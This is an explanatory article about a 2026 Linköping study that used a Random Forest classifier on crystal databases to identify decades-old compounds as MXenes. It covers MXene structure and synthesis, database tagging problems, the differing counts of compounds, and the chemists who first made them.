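# What Linköping's rediscovery of 33 MXenes shows about AI mining of forgotten scientific records

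## What is a MXene, and what did the Linköping team report?

MXenes (pronounced "maxines") are a family of layered materials whose sheets are only a few atoms thick. In the standard definition, each sheet is made of a transition metal, such as titanium, and carbon or nitrogen, with other atoms attached to both faces. Researchers at Drexel University in Philadelphia made the first MXene in 2010 and published it in 2011. Others have since proposed many uses for MXenes, including in batteries, antennas, water filters and medical devices.

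On 29 October 2026, Linköping University in Sweden announced that its researchers, with colleagues abroad, had used machine learning to search crystal databases and found 33 previously unrecognized MXenes. Chemists had already made these compounds, often decades earlier, but had recorded them under other names. The team also made 11 compounds that it reports as new.

### The sheet, atom by atom

The first MXene was titanium carbide, Ti3C2. A sheet of it has five layers, each one atom thick: titanium, carbon, titanium, carbon, titanium. The carbon atoms sit in the hollows between the titanium layers. The titanium atoms on the two faces can form more bonds, so they normally attach to oxygen, fluorine, or hydroxyl (an oxygen atom with a hydrogen attached) from their surroundings. Chemists call these additions terminations, and with them the sheet is seven layers thick.

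The general formula is M(n+1)X(n)T(x), where M is the metal, X is carbon or nitrogen and T stands for the terminations. The number of X layers is n, and the metal always has one more layer because it forms both faces. In Ti3C2, n is 2. According to Anasori and Naguib (2023), in *Two-dimensional MXenes*, n runs from 1 to 4, and x, the number of terminations per formula unit, is usually about 2. Published layer counts differ because some include the terminations. VahidMohammadi, Rosen and Gogotsi (2021), in *The world of two-dimensional carbides and nitrides (MXenes)*, exclude them and give three, five, seven or nine layers (2n + 1). Li, Huang and Gogotsi (2025), in the MXene chapter of *The 2D Materials Roadmap*, include them and give the thickest kind 11 layers (2n + 3) and a thickness of nearly 1.5 nanometres.

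All the compounds in the Linköping search have the simplest structure, with n equal to 1 and both faces fully covered. The formula is then M2XT2, and the sheet has five layers in the order T, M, X, M, T. In yttrium carbide fluoride, Y2CF2, the layers are fluorine, yttrium, carbon, yttrium and fluorine. A computer can easily look for the 2:1:2 ratio of atoms, but atoms in that ratio can also form structures without sheets, so a search must also check where the atoms sit.

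The standard definition is also narrower than the one the Linköping team used. Li, Huang and Gogotsi take M to be an early transition metal, from the left-hand part of the periodic table's middle block, and X to be carbon or nitrogen. The team also allowed lanthanides and actinides as M, and "related light elements" such as sulfur and phosphorus as X. This is one reason it is open to dispute whether everything the team found is a MXene.

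### Etching a MAX phase

Most MXenes come from a MAX phase, a bulk layered crystal in which M and X mean the same as before and A is an element such as aluminium or silicon. The first MXene came from Ti3AlC2, which contains the same titanium carbide slabs as the MXene, with a single layer of aluminium atoms between slabs. Chemists typically make MAX phases by heating powders of the elements together at 1,350 to 1,600 °C.

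Within a slab, metal and carbon bond strongly. The aluminium is more reactive and bonds more weakly to the slabs, so an acid can dissolve it and leave the slabs behind. Brian Wyatt, a researcher quoted in Argonne National Laboratory's *From atomic chaos to custom materials*, likens a MAX phase to a textbook with all its pages glued shut, where the chemist has to dissolve the glue and coax out a page.

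In 2010 Michael Naguib, then a PhD student at Drexel, was trying to turn Ti3AlC2 into an electrode for lithium-ion batteries, according to a 2024 feature in C&EN, the news magazine of the American Chemical Society. The material would not take up lithium, so his advisers, Yury Gogotsi and Michel Barsoum, suggested etching out the aluminium to make room. Naguib tried this with hydrofluoric acid that August and got a black powder. Under an electron microscope, it proved to be stacks of sheets a few atoms thick. He first thought it was graphene, the one-atom-thick form of carbon, but chemical analysis found titanium as well as carbon. The name MXene keeps the M and the X, drops the A that the acid removed, and takes its ending from graphene.

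*Two‐Dimensional Nanocrystals Produced by Exfoliation of Ti3AlC2* (Naguib, Kurtoglu and colleagues, 2011) described the result and noted that Ti3AlC2 was one of more than 60 related compounds. The acid might work on others too, and for the next decade chemists searching for new MXenes largely looked for new MAX phases to etch. Anasori and Naguib count about 70 MAX phases made before 2011 and more than 150 by 2023.

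The etching method also determines which chemical groups cover the sheet's faces. Hydrofluoric acid in water leaves a mixture of fluorine, oxygen and hydroxyl, in proportions that vary with the acid's strength, the temperature and the washing. Molten metal salts, a later alternative, can produce faces covered only with chlorine, bromine or iodine. These terminations are the part of the sheet that touches water, ions or air, and they also affect how electrons move inside it. According to C&EN, bare MXenes conduct like metals, while others become semiconductors when chemists change the surface or the metal.

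MXenes can also be made without etching. Li, Huang and Gogotsi recount that chemists proposed a direct route in 2023, in which metals and metal halides (compounds with chlorine or a similar element) react with graphite, methane or nitrogen to form the MXene in one step. This route involves no MAX phase, yet chemists still accept the product as a MXene. That supports defining MXenes by their structure rather than by how they are made. A search through old records depends on such a definition, because the compounds in them did not come from etched MAX phases either.

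### Stacks and separate sheets

After the acid treatment, the sheets are still stacked. This multilayer MXene is a powder whose grains look like partly opened accordions under the microscope. Only weak forces hold the sheets together, chiefly van der Waals attraction (the faint pull between any two neighbouring surfaces) and hydrogen bonds. To get single sheets, chemists use a second step called delamination, in which they insert molecules such as dimethyl sulfoxide, or ions surrounded by water, between the layers to push them apart.

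Researchers call both the stacks and the separated flakes MXenes, so the difference is easy to miss. Much of what made MXenes attractive, such as printable inks, requires separated flakes, but the Linköping result concerns stacks. In the team's August preprint, *Data-driven discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes*, Saffar Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues (2026) define a multilayer MXene as a compound built from M2X slabs with a third element on their surfaces, "such that delamination would yield" M2XT2 sheets. A compound can meet this definition even if nobody has separated its layers. The team argues that the wider gaps in the bromine-bearing compounds should make them easier to separate, but reports no experiment in which anyone did so.

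### Why the family drew so much work

Ti3C2 conducts electricity well and mixes readily with water. Graphene conducts well but repels water, and most materials that mix readily with water conduct badly. Anasori and Naguib give Ti3C2's conductivity as up to 24,000 siemens per centimetre, roughly a twenty-fifth of copper's, which is high for a material that can be sprayed from an airbrush. Its flakes carry a negative charge, so they repel each other and stay suspended in water without additives. A film of overlapping flakes also keeps the properties of a single flake, which Babak Anasori told C&EN is "a killer point of MXenes." Graphene films do not keep them as well.

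MXenes are also thin, so they have a large surface area for their weight, which is useful wherever ions or molecules have to reach the material. Chemists can adjust their properties by changing the metal, mixing several metals, swapping carbon for nitrogen, adding layers, replacing the terminations or inserting ions between the sheets. C&EN reported that about 70,000 scientists in more than 100 countries were working on MXenes.

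Commercial use has lagged far behind. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Engineering MXene Nanomaterials*, list the obstacles as of this summer: sheets oxidise in damp air and in water, separated flakes stack together again, and batches differ because small changes in the etching change the product. Hydrofluoric acid is also a serious hazard, and a factory would need a lot of it. These problems explain why the Linköping announcement gave nearly as much space to a new way of making MXenes as to the search.

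Before the Linköping report, Anasori and Naguib (2023) counted about 50 MXene compositions, and C&EN reported "more than 50" a year later, with thousands more predicted by computer. In *Synthesis of Three Isoelemental MXenes and Their Structure−Property Relationships*, Downes, Shuck and colleagues (2024) counted nearly 50, leaving out mixtures of metals and counting each core only once, whatever its terminations. The Linköping team counts Gd2CF2, Gd2CCl2 and Gd2CBr2 as three compounds, but Downes and colleagues would count them as one. Under their rule, the 11 new compounds would count as six, so adding Linköping's 33 to the earlier 50 would give a total that does not mean much.

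Another team was also adding to the total. In 2023 Anasori and Naguib wrote that nobody had yet etched a MXene out of a MAX phase containing lanthanides, the row of metals from lanthanum to lutetium that makes up most of the rare earths. Xia and Huang (2026) reported in *新型二维材料镧系MXene首次合成*, for China's Science and Technology Daily, that a team led from Ningbo in China had made lanthanide MXenes without etching, by inserting carbon into layered lanthanide halides. The team had published the work in Nature by July 2026. The 11 Linköping compounds belong to the same rare-earth branch of the MXene family.

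### What a crystal database holds

A crystal is a small box of atoms repeated in three directions. A description of the whole crystal needs only the size and shape of the box, the positions of the atoms in it and the symmetry that relates them. In holmium carbide fluoride, Ho2CF2, the box holds five atoms and measures 3.64 ångströms along the sheet and 6.32 across it (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). Crystallographers store such descriptions in a Crystallographic Information File, or CIF, a text format that the International Union of Crystallography developed in 1991. According to the Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *Crystallographic Information File*, it is the basis on which researchers submit structures to journals and databases. A search program can read the atoms' positions from a CIF regardless of what the discoverers called the compound, which decade they worked in or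 which language they published in.

The Linköping team searched two large databases of calculated material properties, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database. The *Introduction* to the Materials Project's documentation describes a US Department of Energy effort to compute the properties of materials in advance, and states that all its core data come from calculation. The main method is density functional theory, the standard quantum-mechanical way to work out the energy and properties of a crystal. Even a compound that chemists have had samples of since 1949 therefore appears there with a calculated geometry. The calculated dimensions of a crystal's repeating unit are usually only 1 to 3 per cent too large, but the documentation warns of significant errors in the distance between layers, which is a weakness when searching for layered materials.

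Unlike these familiar compounds, others exist only as calculations. A June 2026 release brought the number of entries from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that predicts new crystals with AI, to 117,000. Such an entry may describe the atoms correctly even if no one has made the material, or can make it. A CIF exported from it looks the same as one for a compound that has been made.

A separate label distinguishes the two kinds. According to a reply on behalf of the Materials Project in the forum thread *How is the 'theoretical' tag determined?*, staff compare each structure with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a collection of published crystal structures. If a matching structure there is marked "experimental", the entry counts as made; otherwise it counts as theoretical. The label thus depends on that database being complete and on the match succeeding, and at the time of the reply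 the comparison skipped crystals in which some atomic sites are only partly filled. The lack of an experimental tag is weak evidence that nobody has made a compound, while having one is much better evidence that somebody has, though not necessarily recently or in quantity.

### The announcement of 29 October 2026

The paper appeared online in *Science* on the day of the announcement, under the same title as the August preprint. Linköping University's *Hidden and forgotten 2D materials are discovered with AI* (2026) names Ali Saffar Shamshirgar as first author and credits the work to Johanna Rosén's research group and colleagues in Estonia and Finland. The Estonian colleagues work at Tallinn University of Technology. Topias Jussila and Maarit Karppinen, who are listed as authors in *Science* but not in the preprint, are presumably the Finnish colleagues.

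The university reports 33 MXenes that already existed and 11 new ones; the preprint gives 38 instead of 33. The researchers nicknamed the work the Treasure Chest Project, and the preprint uses "Treasure Chest" for the unrecognised compounds themselves. The university also describes a synthesis that takes a few seconds, needs no external heating and uses less water and fewer hazardous chemicals than before. The preprint gives a time of about five minutes, including cooling, after a brief electrical ignition. The university says the materials may prove suitable for water purification, energy storage, telecommunications and biomedicine. The researchers measured the powders' structure, composition and optical properties, but the preprint describes no trial in a battery, an antenna, a filter or living tissue.

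A headline figure of 33 or 38 discoveries can suggest that many new powders in Linköping. In fact the search and the laboratory work produced separate lists, which overlap in only a few places. The preprint gives the fullest account of both:

| Compounds in the August 2026 preprint | Number |
|---|---|
| **Found in records** | |
| Described as MXenes when first made | 8 |
| Made before 2011, recognised as MXenes later | 4 |
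| Made earlier, never recognised (the Treasure Chest) | 38 |
| **Made in the laboratory by the team** | |
| Already known as a MXene (Y2CF2) | 1 |
| Remade from the Treasure Chest | 5 |
| New | 11 |
| **Calculated to be stable, not made by the team** | 26 |

For 33 of the 38 Treasure Chest compounds, then, the evidence is what earlier chemists published plus the team's analysis of the structure. The match with the university's figure of 33 looks like a coincidence, since the university describes its 33 as the total identified. The 11 new compounds were not in any record. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues arrived at them by analogy, after seeing which combinations of elements recurred among the old ones.

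Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues call the 26 compounds they calculated hypothetical, but at least two had already been reported. The set covers yttrium and the lanthanides with fluorine, chlorine and bromine, so it includes Gd2CCl2 and Lu2CCl2, which are in the Treasure Chest with first reports from 1994 and 1987.

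## How did the search work, and what did machine learning contribute?

The team looked for database entries describing compounds that have the layered atomic structure of a MXene and that somebody has already made. A machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort things, identified the structure. To find out whether a compound had been made, the team used database labels and then searched the literature.

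Searching the databases for "MXene" would have found very little. Biby and Musgrave (2026), in *High-Fidelity In Silico Dataset of Ordered Binary and Ternary MXenes*, counted four multilayer MXenes in the Materials Project (Ti3C2, Ti3N2, V2C and Cr3N2), all without terminations. In the Computational 2D Materials Database, which holds calculated single sheets, they counted 72 MXenes among 16,905 entries. Yet *Machine learning assisted High-Throughput study of M4X3Tx MXenes* (2026) used 275 from the same database to train a model. The two counts may rest on different releases or different rules, but either way it is better to search by the positions of the atoms than by the label.

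### From two databases to 50 compounds

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues first searched the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database for entries with three elements in the ratio 2:1:2. They limited M and X to elements allowed by their broad definition of a MXene, and the surface atoms, T, to a set that included oxygen and the halogens (such as fluorine and chlorine).

The pools matter because many compounds have the ratio without the right elements. BaFe2As2, the parent compound of a family of superconductors, has the ratio, but barium is not a light element, so it cannot fill the X position. The preprint reports 541 candidates that met both conditions.

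A formula doesn't show where the atoms are, so the team next computed structural descriptors from each candidate's CIF. A descriptor is a number that summarises some aspect of a crystal's geometry, so programs can use it to compare crystals. From a CIF for Ho2CF2, for example, a program can calculate that the repeating unit is 6.32 ångströms high, including a gap of 1.44 ångströms between the fluorine atoms of one sheet and those of the next.

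The team then compared four types of classifier, using 525 structures with a MXene-like arrangement and 525 without as training examples, and chose a Random Forest, a method old by the field's standards, which the statistician Leo Breiman published in 2001. A Random Forest is made up of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the descriptors, such as whether a distance is above a certain value, that leads to a classification. A single tree tends to pick up quirks of its training examples. A Random Forest therefore uses many trees, each built from a different random sample of the examples and with a random choice of descriptors at each question, and averages their results. The quirks differ from tree to tree, so averaging cancels much of their effect.

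The average is a number between 0 and 1, which the team treats as a probability. If a forest had 1,000 trees and each gave a plain yes or no, a score of 0.874 would mean that 874 of them had classified the compound as MXene-like. The score measures how closely a structure resembles the MXene-like examples, not whether anyone has made the compound or could make it. The team set the cut-off at 0.8, and 270 of the 541 candidates cleared it.

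Only 33 of the 270 carried an experimental tag. The team searched the literature for the rest and reports finding 17 more that chemists had made. The text names only 16 of them, but 17 is probably right, because 33 and 17 add up to the 50 compounds in the final list. Those 50 are the 8 known MXenes, the 4 older compounds that others had already recognised, and the 38 of the Treasure Chest.

| Stage of the search, August 2026 preprint | Compounds |
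|---|---|
| Permitted elements in the ratio 2:1:2 | 541 |
| Classifier probability above 0.8 | 270 |
| Of these, with an experimental tag | 33 |
| Without a tag, but reported in the literature | 17 |
| Final list | 50 |

### Two compounds, step by step

Gadolinium carbide fluoride, Gd2CF2, reached the list without anyone having to look anything up. It has two gadolinium atoms, one carbon and two fluorines, which is the right ratio, and gadolinium, a lanthanide, was in the team's pool of metals. The classifier gave its structure a probability of 0.874. German chemists had described the compound in 1991, so the entry's experimental tag was correct.

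The classifier gave yttrium carbide chloride, Y2CCl2, a higher probability, 0.958, but the compound was then excluded because its database entry had no experimental tag, which suggested it had only been calculated. Hwu, Ziebarth and colleagues had reported it in *Inorganic Chemistry* in 1986. Their paper's title writes the general formula as M2Cl2C, with the chlorine before the carbon, so even a text search for "Y2CCl2" could have missed it. The team found the paper and put the compound back.

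The team later made both compounds again in its own laboratory, so there is little doubt that both exist. The classifier could not have distinguished them by whether they exist, because both have the right shape, and the only difference between the two cases was the quality of a label.

### How much of the narrowing the classifier did

The Materials Project alone has well over 100,000 entries. The team did most of the narrowing with a rule about formulas that involves no machine learning, which left 541 compounds. The classifier then halved the list to 270. Filtering by experimental tags cut it to 33, but also removed 17 compounds that belonged on the list.

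That way of counting is a little unfair to the classifier, since the formula rule had the easier task. Most entries in a large database look nothing like M2XT2 and are easy to discard. The classifier handled the remaining 541, where a compound can have the right formula but the wrong structure. Still, a crystallographer who spent two minutes on each structure would finish in 18 hours. The classifier probably saved more time in the literature search, which is slow and would otherwise have had to cover about twice as many compounds.

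The formula rule also limited the classifier's mistakes. A hypothetical classifier might accept 95 per cent of true MXene structures and wrongly accept 5 per cent of everything else. In a pool where half the structures are MXene-like, 95 per cent of its acceptances are correct. But in a pool of 100,000 entries of which 270 are MXene-like, it accepts about 257 of the 270 and nearly 5,000 of the others, so about 19 in every 20 acceptances are wrong. An accuracy figure from a test with equal numbers of MXenes and non-MXenes therefore means little unless one knows what mixture the classifier will be used on. In this search the mixture seems to have been favourable, since half of the candidates cleared a fairly strict cut-off.

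A cut-off of 0.9 instead of 0.8 would have excluded Gd2CF2, one of the clearest cases on the list. The 271 candidates that scored below 0.8 got no tag check or literature search, so the search missed any MXenes among them. Wrongly accepted candidates are less of a concern, because someone who reads up on a compound will usually notice that its structure doesn't fit.

### Would a plain rule have found the same compounds?

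The team compared four kinds of classifier with one another, which cannot show whether a classifier was needed. One was probably unnecessary for most of these compounds.

This is because the structure is so simple. The preprint describes Tm2CF2, the thulium member of the family, with the crystal symmetry P-3m1. Four numbers then define the whole crystal: the width and height of the repeating unit, and the heights of the metal and surface layers. The carbon sits at the origin, and the symmetry determines the other positions. A few lines of code could sort the five layers by height and accept any compound in which they run T, M, X, M, T.

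Such a rule would have to allow for differences in stacking and magnetism, though, which is not hard if its designer anticipates them. Sheets can stack in more than one way, and each way has its own symmetry. Biby and Musgrave note that stacked MXenes inherit P63/mmc symmetry from their parent MAX phases. Tm2CF2 has a different symmetry, so a search modelled on etched MXenes would have missed it. Yttrium carbide bromide has been recorded in two stackings. Magnetism can also affect symmetry. In the team's calculations for Gd2CF2, the magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms point in opposite directions, which lowers the symmetry from hexagonal to orthorhombic. A strict match on symmetry could miss the compound if the database's label took magnetism into account.

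The gap between sheets is harder to write a rule for. In Ho2CF2 the gap is 1.44 ångströms out of 6.32, which leaves 4.88 for the sheet. The sheet's five layers have four spacings between them, which average 1.22 ångströms, not much less than the gap. In the bromide, Ho2CBr2, the gap is 3.22 ångströms out of 9.76, about twice the average spacing inside the sheet. A rule based on the bromide might reasonably require a gap of at least 2 ångströms, which would exclude the fluoride. A classifier can weigh the gap against other descriptors instead of applying one limit to everything, if its training examples cover both cases.

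Crystallographers have had tools for this kind of search for years. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which the German institute FIZ Karlsruhe publishes, groups crystals into structure types, meaning sets of compounds whose atoms follow the same pattern. As FIZ Karlsruhe's *about icsd* explains, the grouping uses properties that are easy to check:

- the ANX formula, which replaces the elements with letters for positive, neutral and negative atoms;
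- the Pearson symbol, which gives the lattice and the number of atoms in the repeating unit;
- the Wyckoff sequence, which lists the kinds of symmetry position that the atoms occupy;
- the ratio of the unit's height to its width, known as c/a.

According to FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD 2021*, a brochure for the database, 80 per cent of its structures are assigned to one of about 9,000 types, and users can search for all the structures of a type at once. A chemist who suspected that Gd2CF2 was a MXene could have looked up its type and searched for the other compounds of that type. The results would have been incomplete, because a fifth of the structures had no type and the fluorides and bromides may well be listed under different types (c/a is 1.74 in Ho2CF2 but 2.62 in Ho2CBr2). The search would still have been a good start, and it required no machine learning, only somebody who suspected that old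 rare-earth halides were worth checking.

The classifier's advantage is that nobody had to foresee all these variations and write them down. That should matter more in families of materials whose shape is harder to define, and the team argues that its approach will carry over to other families. Running a layer-order rule on the same 541 candidates would test this advantage for M2XT2 compounds by showing which of the 270 the rule misses.

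### What the classifier learned from

Chemists had made only about 50 MXenes before this work, so most of the 525 MXene-like examples must be calculated structures, or known compounds that have the same atomic arrangement but go by other names.

The team had to decide which structures were MXene-like before training the classifier. If they used a rule about symmetry or the order of the layers, the classifier learned an approximation to that rule, and the search could have used the rule directly. If they picked the examples by eye, the classifier learned to copy their judgement, including on borderline cases such as the oxysulfides. Either way, the classifier's output depends on the team's definition of a MXene.

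If the examples came from the same databases as the 541 candidates, some compounds may also have been in both sets, and the counts alone do not rule this out. A Random Forest usually gives high scores to the examples it was trained on, because its trees were fitted to them. For a compound in both sets, a probability of 0.95 would partly reflect its training label. This would inflate any accuracy figure that included such compounds. It would do much less harm to the final list, because anyone can open a CIF and check the order of the layers. The five Treasure Chest compounds that the team remade also have X-ray measurements on fresh powder.

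### Why so many entries lacked tags

The experimental tag was the least reliable part of the search. Chemists had demonstrably made all 50 compounds in the final list, but 17 had no tag. Those 17 included all eight compounds that chemists had described as MXenes from the start, so a search by tags alone would have found obscure carbide halides from the 1980s but none of those eight.

The tag depends on a match in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database. These eight may lack a match because papers on new MXenes often concentrate on what the powder does and may not supply a full crystal structure. Materials Project users have run into missing tags elsewhere. In *Errors of determining if materials are experimentally observed*, a thread on the project's support forum, robinzyb pointed out that the website listed the cubic form of gallium nitride as never observed, even though many papers describe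 it and the entry had several matches in the crystal database. A staff member saw the correct label on the same page, but the user checked again and still saw the wrong one.

A match can also fail for reasons unrelated to the chemistry. The calculation that produces an entry lets the atoms settle into new positions, which may be some distance from where the original chemists found them. To allow for this, staff compare both the starting structure and the settled one with the published record, according to the forum reply in *How is the 'theoretical' tag determined?* In *Conflicts between theoretical tag and icsd_ids tag*, Peking_jo listed four entries that were still tagged as theoretical even though they had matches. The explanation was that the crystal database includes some calculated structures too, and the Materials Project carries their status over. The same reply adds that compounds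 count as theoretical "only as far as we know."

Other teams have run into the problem while trying to make new materials. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a search through 4.4 million candidate structures for ones that a laboratory could make. The researchers treated structures labelled "theoretical" as new, but some of the highest-ranked ones had already been made. The Linköping team was looking for such cases, but they disappointed these researchers, who blamed the lack of any single accurate database of everything that chemists have synthesised.

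The underlying problem is that a missing tag is weak evidence, which people who apply machine learning to MXenes have known for some time. In *Prediction of Synthesis of 2D Metal Carbides and Nitrides (MXenes)* (2019), Frey, Wang and colleagues wanted to predict which unmade MXenes a chemist could make. They had 10 successes among 66 possible compounds and no confirmed failures, because chemists rarely publish failures and had never tried most of the 66. So they treated the other 56 as unlabelled. Their program repeatedly picked some of these at random, treated them as failures for that round, and trained a decision tree on the result. Each compound's score was its average over the trees that had not used it in training. They identified 18 promising MXenes this way without declaring any compound impossible.

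The Linköping classifier did not have this problem, because a crystal without layers really is a negative example of a layered one. The tag filter did, because it treated "no tag" as "not made". That assumption cut the list from 270 to 33, and the literature search corrected for it.

A related paper gives some reason to doubt that the search found everything. *Prediction of MAX-to-Mxene Convertibility Using Constrained Clustering* (Ohl, Dahlqvist and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict which MAX phases a chemist can turn into MXenes. Four of its authors, including Johanna Rosén, also worked on the Treasure Chest search. The team compiled 16 MAX phases with a published conversion and built its model before coming across six more conversions in the literature, two of them from 2020. Specialists looking for papers in their own field had therefore missed 6 out of 22. They left the six out of the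 training and used them as a test, and the model picked out at least two, Nb2GaC and Zr2AlC.

In the Treasure Chest search, the papers were decades older, some were in German, and none of the early ones could have used the word MXene. After the literature search, there was still no known record of anyone making 220 of the 270 structures. Most of these have probably only been calculated, with no attempt to make them, but it would be surprising if that were true of all 220.

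### What the 2:1:2 rule leaves out

The search could not have found Ti3C2, the first MXene and still the most studied. Its ratio with terminations is 3:2:2, so the formula rule discards it before the classifier processes any geometry. The rule also discards every MXene with thicker sheets. It excludes the four multilayer MXenes that Biby and Musgrave found in the Materials Project as well, because none of them has surface atoms. The two counts of MXenes in that database therefore have no compound in common.

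The filter also requires a whole-number ratio of three elements, which excludes MXenes with the mixed terminations that acid etching leaves, with two metals in one sheet, or with missing atoms. Chemists in the 1990s wrote yttrium carbide bromide as Y2Br2C1-x, meaning that some carbon positions were empty. The compound can pass the filter only because a database also holds an idealised version with every position full.

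These exclusions explain why the search returned only 12 compounds already recognised as MXenes, although chemists had made about 50. The comparison is rough because the two counts follow different rules, but the search was clearly not a survey of the whole family. It could easily be extended by changing the ratio to 3:2:2 or 4:3:2, though the classifier would need new examples of thicker sheets.

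A gap in the databases themselves is harder to fix. *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) identified 1,990 three-element compositions that have experimental reports in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database but no entry in the Materials Project. Every M2XT2 compound has three elements, so some could be among them. The Open Quantum Materials Database may include some of the missing compositions, which is a good reason to search it as well as the Materials Project. A model's predictions are a poor substitute for the missing records. The paper's new model, trained on Materials Project data, classed only 867 of the 1,990 as compounds that chemists could make, although chemists had reported all of them.

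### Thirty-three or thirty-eight?

Linköping University gave no reason for announcing 33 existing MXenes about two months after the preprint had listed 38.

The university's 33 may not be the preprint's count of 33 candidates with experimental tags, because the two descriptions do not match well. The tagged compounds were an intermediate group in the team's search. They exclude Y2CCl2, which the preprint counts in the Treasure Chest and which the team went on to make, and they may include compounds that were not forgotten. None of the eight known MXenes had a tag, so all 33 tagged compounds come from the other 42 on the list: the 38 in the Treasure Chest and 4 that others had already recognised. Between 29 and 33 of the tagged compounds therefore belong to the Treasure Chest, depending on how many of those 4 had tags.

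Nor is the university likely to have left out the five remade compounds, since it gives 33 as the total.

The simplest explanation is that the list changed between the two versions. Two authors joined the paper in that time, so it was still under revision, and reviewers may have objected to some compounds or asked for a narrower definition. The team has not publicly confirmed this, and the reason remains unclear. Current evidence does not suggest that five of the compounds turned out not to exist.

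The choice of version affects other totals as well. According to the preprint, the work adds 49 members to the MXene family, 38 old compounds and 11 new ones. With the university's figure of 33 old compounds, the total is 44. The preprint also gives a figure of 50 multilayer MXenes, which covers only the database search and includes the 12 that chemists already knew about but none of the 11 new ones.

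## Why had nobody recognised these compounds as MXenes?

The chemists who first made these compounds described them carefully, and several knew that the atoms lay in sheets. But they were interested in other things, such as plutonium chemistry, bonding in clusters of metal atoms, and superconductivity. After 2011, researchers seeking new MXenes looked mainly for new MAX phases to etch, and that search could not have led them to these compounds.

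Of the 38 compounds in the August preprint, 16 are oxysulfides, which combine a metal with oxygen and sulfur. Another 11 are carbides or nitrides whose outer atoms are fluorine, chlorine or bromine. The remaining 11 are of various types, including four compounds of thorium or uranium. The reports of these compounds date from 1949 to 2016.

### Who made them, and what they wanted to know

The oldest come from William Zachariasen, a physicist who did the X-ray identification work at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Chemists there made plutonium compounds, and Zachariasen identified them from their X-ray patterns. After the war he published a series of papers on crystals of the 5f elements, the row of the periodic table that contains uranium and plutonium. The seventh, in 1949, gave the structure of three oxysulfides: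 Ce2O2S, La2O2S and Pu2O2S. Much of the series sorts compounds by the pattern of their atoms. A companion paper, *Crystal chemical studies of the 5f-series of elements. X. Sulfides and oxysulfides* (Zachariasen, 1949), assigned other compounds to patterns that were already known, such as that of rock salt for CeS and US.

The Linköping list includes the cerium and lanthanum oxysulfides but not Pu2O2S, although the team allowed plutonium as a metal. All three have the same structure, according to *Ce2O2S Structure* (Eckert, Divilov and colleagues, 2024), an entry in a library of crystal structures. The two databases may have had no usable entry for the plutonium compound, or the classifier may have scored it below the cut-off.

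Harry Eick of Michigan State University made most of the other oxysulfides and published them in 1958 as "rare earth mono-thio oxides". According to *The Mass Spectrometric Investigation of Neodymium Mono-Thio Oxide*, a 1965 master's thesis by his student Jacobs, Eick treated some of the metal oxides with carbon disulfide and heated the others with thioacetamide, another source of sulfur. Eick covered every lanthanide except cerium and promethium, but the only structural detail he reported was the dimensions of each compound's repeating unit. Seven years later, Jacobs found very little published work on the compounds beyond how to make them.

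Jacobs thought of an oxysulfide as an ordinary oxide, M2O3, with one oxygen atom replaced by sulfur, and wanted to know whether it would evaporate like one. She heated Nd2O2S to between 2,091 and 2,465 kelvin and measured the vapour. The reaction took 209 kilocalories per mole, close to the 214 already known for the oxide. She didn't need to know whether the solid consisted of sheets to answer her question.

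John Corbett's group at Iowa State University came much closer to MXenes. It studied chlorides with unusually little chlorine, in which the metal atoms bond to one another. Six metal atoms often form an octahedral cage held together by one small atom inside it, such as carbon or nitrogen. By the time Corbett (1992) reviewed this work in *Coordination chemistry in the solid state*, chemists had put about 24 elements into such cages.

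The layered compounds were one end of a series. Hwu's 1985 doctoral dissertation, *Synthesis and characterization of new reduced scandium chlorides stabilized by interstitial atoms*, describes scandium compounds with separate cages, others whose cages join into chains, and finally Sc2Cl2C and Sc2Cl2N, whose cages merge into continuous double sheets of metal. The group published the last two in 1986, together with yttrium and zirconium relatives. A related bonding study, *Photoelectron and extended-Hueckel study of the double-metal-layered zirconium monochloride*, treats Zr2Cl2C both as zirconium chloride with carbon inserted and as a product of joining carbon-centred clusters. The chemists wanted to know how much of the bonding in a single cage remained in a sheet.

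The chemists also put other atoms between the sheets. *Interstitial and intercalation chemistry of the double-metal-layered yttrium monochloride* reports carbon-containing yttrium chlorides with an added alkali metal, from lithium to caesium, made by heating the ingredients in sealed tantalum tubes at 950 °C for one to three weeks. Putting atoms between the sheets resembles the first step of delamination, but the abstract mentions no attempt to obtain single sheets.

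Arndt Simon and Hansjürgen Mattausch worked on similar compounds at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart. Their group reported seven of the 38: four carbide halides between 1985 and 1995, and three phosphide halides in 2007. *Two New Yttrium Carbide Boride Iodides*, by Oeckler, Mattausch and Simon, explains that small atoms stabilise many rare-earth halides by sitting inside groups of metal atoms. The group also had a more specific reason to study layered carbides, which was superconductivity, the subject of *Superconductivity in Layered Structures of Rare‐Earth Carbide Halides* (Simon, Mattausch and colleagues, 1991). A 1996 paper by the group concerns superconductors of the type M2X2C2 (X is the halogen), which have two carbon atoms per formula where the MXene-like compounds have one. Gd2CBr2 was first reported in 1985 alongside Gd2C2Br2, a compound of that type.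 The single-carbon compounds were therefore probably a side product of a search for something else, though the group did study the magnetism of one of them, Ho2CF2.

Two of the 38 compounds were reported after the first MXene, in papers whose titles don't mention MXenes. In 2013 Zhang, Yoshikawa and colleagues made Hf2SN2 by using sulfur to link layers of hafnium nitride. In 2016 Chen, Das and colleagues described Hf2PTe2 in a paper about a candidate Dirac metal, a material in which some electrons behave as if they had no mass.

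### Testing the explanations

Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues explain this only briefly. They write that the compounds were "historically classified under different material taxonomies" and that database labels lag behind the literature. In the university's announcement, Rosén says that the literature contains a great deal that researchers do not know about. The other explanations in the table are inferences. The counts come from the preprint's list of compounds and the titles of the papers it cites.

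| Possible reason | Basis | Compounds it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Classed as another kind of material | The team gives this reason, and the old papers support it | 38 |
| Not made by etching a MAX phase | Inference, which later MXene papers support | 38 |
| First made before 2011 | The dates show this | 36 |
| X is neither carbon nor nitrogen | Inference from the standard definition | 27 |
| Metal absent from earlier MXenes | Inference from the team's list of new metals | 25 |
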